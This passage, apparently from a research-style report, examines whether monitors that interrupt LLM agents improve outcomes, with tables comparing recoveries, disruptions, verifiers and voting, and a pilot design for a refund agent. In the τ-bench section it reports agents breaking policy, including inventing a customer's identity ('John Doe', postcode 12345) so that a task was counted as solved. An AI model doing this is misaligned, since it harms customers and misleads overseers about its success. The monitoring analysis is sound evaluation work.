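If a critic could predict every failure perfectly, the monitor would never interrupt a run that would succeed, so the disruption rate would be zero and the gain would be $f\,r$. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this upper limit for rollback on HotPotQA and compared it with running each task twice and always keeping the better result.

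| Model | No interrupts | Perfectly timed rollback | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Qwen fails 43 out of 100 tasks. A second ordinary run solves 11 of those, while perfectly timed rollbacks rescue about 8. Both figures are upper limits that are hard to reach, because choosing the better run takes good judgement, as does timing a rollback. When just one of two runs had succeeded, the critic picked it in only 9 of 19 cases. Two complete runs also use about twice the computation, and the shop can't make two payments to a customer and then choose which one to keep. It can, however, sample several decisions before carrying one out.

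An interruption layer can't raise an agent's accuracy by more than the agent's failure rate. If the refund agent already handles 97% of cases correctly, a perfect layer adds three percentage points. Sethi (2026) points out in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that this also limits what a test can detect. A method that ranks right answers above wrong ones may help a builder withhold doubtful answers, but it corrects them only if the replacements are better.

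Sethi's main example is a verifier that rewords the prompt three times and counts how often the model makes the same proposal. If agreement falls below half, the verifier replaces the proposal with a new sample. On 30 simulated household tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, the verifier's scores ranked successful runs above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.990. But the agent solved the same 11 tasks with and without the verifier. Over three repetitions, adding the verifier changed no outcome, and the agent made 4.32 times as many model calls as it did without it. Sethi did not record how often the verifier replaced a proposal in this test, so the replacements may have been useless or rare.

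A larger test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash included 60 arithmetic problems. The model solved 56 without help, which left four errors to correct. A paired test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach p < 0.05. Correcting all four errors would give p = 0.125, so even a perfect verifier could not have produced a significant result. None of the three verifier-based methods replaced any answers. One answer changed from wrong to right, but the model also gave different answers to identical requests on that problem.

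On 60 household tasks, the verifier-based methods recovered three failures. Methods that sampled several proposals and took a vote recovered the same three and two more. One voting method, which stopped sampling once the proposals agreed, raised success from 86.7% to 93.3% with 2.2 times as many calls. The three verifier-based methods reached 90.0% to 91.7% with 3.0 to 4.1 times as many. The differences are only a few tasks, but they are a reason to compare monitors with voting. A builder who compares a monitor only with a single attempt may credit it with gains that come from trying again.

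### Safe success and longer tasks

A task can also count as a success even though the agent broke a rule. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on airline and online-shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In the basic version, the model acted directly. In the checked version, the same model also planned each step and reviewed each proposed call against the policy. It could revise a rejected call, but after three rejections the last proposal ran anyway.

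The team counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rule on the way.

| Model and domain | Success, basic | Safe success, basic | Success, checked | Safe success, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

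Checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens and produced few safe successes. Most violations in the shop involved invented identifiers. In one case, a customer was reluctant to share her details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

The paper reports that the checker intercepted 94% of forbidden proposals by GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, yet nearly all of that model's successful runs there were still unsafe. The rule that let a call run after three rejections cannot explain this, because it applied in only 28 of the 1,980 checked runs. The checker and the final audit probably counted different things as violations. Code that accepts only identifiers supplied by the customer or returned by a tool would reject invented ones.

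Sah and colleagues also counted how many airline tasks each version had solved after a given number of turns.

| Turns | GPT-OSS-20B, basic | GPT-OSS-20B, checked | GLM-4-9B, basic | GLM-4-9B, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 20.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| 15 | 22.7% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| 30 | 22.7% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 25.3% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, checking lowered success in short conversations, but the difference had disappeared by the end. For GLM-4-9B, the checked version fell behind as conversations grew longer. A builder who tested at only one length could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. The evidence for this pattern is weak, though, because the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and another table in the paper lists the basic version of GLM-4-9B at 17.3% after 15 turns, below the checked version.

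Raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit in the shop from 30 turns to 80 did not improve success, and safe success stayed near zero. More attempts at a rejected call would not have helped much either, because only one of the 28 runs that reached three rejections in a row later succeeded.

A monitor also has more chances to raise a false alarm during long tasks. If each step of a sound run has an independent 2% chance of triggering one, the monitor will interrupt 26% of sound runs with 15 steps and 45% of those with 30.

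### Recoveries that need no interrupt

A monitor can appear to work even when it doesn't help, because agents often correct their own mistakes. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a monitor for Meta's coding agents that looks for loops, failed tool calls and departures from instructions, then adds advice to the conversation. A language model judged that the agent recovered in 91% of the 5,194 runs with a single interrupt, meaning that the agent stopped the behaviour and made progress within the next 15 steps.

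Some interrupted agents would have recovered anyway. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs where agents received no outside help. Agents fixed 54.8% of their errors in computer-use tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. These agents and errors differed from those in the monitor study, so subtracting one study's recovery rate from the other's would not give the monitor's effect. Judging whether interrupts improve recovery requires a matching group of runs that received none.

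Nanda and colleagues have better evidence from a 15-day trial in which they switched the monitor on for half of the live traffic and off for the other half. They report statistically significant reductions in tool-call failures, tokens per session and how often engineers had to step in. This suggests that advice about a specific fault can help in everyday work, although none of these measures shows whether the finished code was correct.

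Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, made a closer comparison by running Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld tasks, saving the state partway through, and continuing each run from that state with and without an interrupt. The interrupt made the agent look at its surroundings again. In some runs, the team had first replaced the agent's latest observation with one from two actions earlier.

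Across 106 tasks, an immediate second look rescued 17 runs and harmed 10 when the observation was out of date. When the observation was correct, it rescued 2 and harmed 6. An average would have hidden most of these changes because rescues and harms offset each other. In another test, the agent had to take the second look but never received the result. This still produced eight of the full interrupt's ten rescues, so the new information was not the main cause.

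The team then trained a program to interrupt only when it predicted a benefit. In 300 new runs, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, as interruptions rescued 11 runs and harmed 2. A simpler program that checked only for faulty observations gained 2.0 points at a similar interrupt rate, and the difference between the two programs could be due to chance. Three quarters of these runs contained a planted fault. The gain was 9.3 points on runs with observations that were two steps out of date. If only 5% of real observations were out of date in this way and the rest were correct, the average gain would be less than half a point.

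### A pilot for the refund agent

The shop can combine these methods in a pilot on a copy of its order system, with simulated customers and no real payments.

1. **Choose the cases.** Draw past cases at random, because a set of unusually hard ones would raise the failure rate and make interrupts look better. Define success as the right outcome with no broken rule.
2. **Run the monitor silently.** Record how often it would fire without letting it act. If it would almost never fire, the pilot can't show whether its interrupts help.
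3. **Run each case at least three times.** Two runs have the layer off and one has it on. Keep everything else the same, including the computing budget.
4. **Count recoveries and disruptions.** Compare the first run with the layer off against each of the other two.
5. **Try simpler alternatives with the same computation.** These should include voting among several proposals and interrupting at random equally often.

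If the layer gives advice, the pilot should also include a generic message. *RIPPLE* (2026) does this with coding agents. Its generic message matches the real critique in length and style but omits the specific fault and its correction. Comparing the two separates the value of the advice from the effect of making the agent pause.

Suppose the shop tests 200 cases, and the agent succeeds in 150 of them on the first run with the layer off.

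| Second run | Recoveries | Disruptions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer off again | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Layer on | 20 | 9 | +11 |

With the layer on, 20 of the 50 failures became successes (a 40% recovery rate), and 9 of the 150 successes became failures (a 6% disruption rate). The agent's failure rate of 25% is above the bar of about 13%, so the layer seems to help. But running the agent again without the layer also turned ten failures into successes, so the layer may have caused only about half of the 20 recoveries. If the layer made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 9 would occur about 6% of the time. The shop should test more cases before relying on the gain.

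Sethi calculates that detecting a five-point improvement with 80% power takes 157 tasks if interrupts never cause a task to fail. Real interrupts do cause some failures, and if they recovered 10% of all tasks and disrupted 5%, the usual formula for paired results gives about 470 tasks. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, which is too small to detect modest gains but can reveal serious harm. For example, 15 disruptions and 2 recoveries among 50 tasks would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

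If the test system can save and copy its state, the shop can also branch each run when the monitor fires, as Xiao and colleagues did. This removes differences that arise before the interrupt and takes less computation than repeating whole conversations. It also lets the shop judge each interrupt by its result, without having people label the right moment to interrupt, which Modgil's annotators barely agreed on.

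The shop should test each rule separately as well as the whole layer, because the gains from a helpful identity rule could hide the harm from a confidence rule. It should also report violations separately from task success, because stopping unverified refunds may be worth a slightly lower success rate.

### Small models, older models and upgrades

Most of the evidence against interrupts comes from models much weaker than today's best. Sah and colleagues used models with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and Vasudev and colleagues' Qwen model had 8 billion. But size alone does not explain the results, because MiniMax is much larger than the Qwen model and lost far more.

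Interruptions could become either more or less worthwhile as models get stronger. Stronger models fail less often and may fix more of their own errors, so there is less to gain from interrupting them. Duan and colleagues compared three models. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8% of its errors, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4%, and Kimi K2.5 fixed 52.7%. But stronger models may also make better use of corrections and be harder to derail with an interruption.

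Naik and colleagues' test of guardrails on Claude Opus 4.5 fits this more hopeful view. Given the recoveries and disruptions in that test, the guardrails would do more good than harm if the agent failed more than about 2% of the time, and it failed 26% of the time. EviAct's enforced checks also raised success for an agent that already solved most of its tasks. In both cases the planner received specific evidence about a fault, so the feedback may explain the better results as much as the model does.

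The condition applies to any model, but its rates need to be measured again for each one. Vasudev and colleagues' counts by model are hard to reuse. For MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA, they list 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged, but their main results show it falling by 26 to 30 points or more.

Upgrading the model can also change which rules are useful. When Meta replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5, the share of runs that ignored instructions fell from 18.7% to 13.2%, but the share that got stuck in loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%. After such a change, the shop should repeat the whole pilot, including the runs with the layer off, because the new planner fails at a different rate and responds differently to interruptions.
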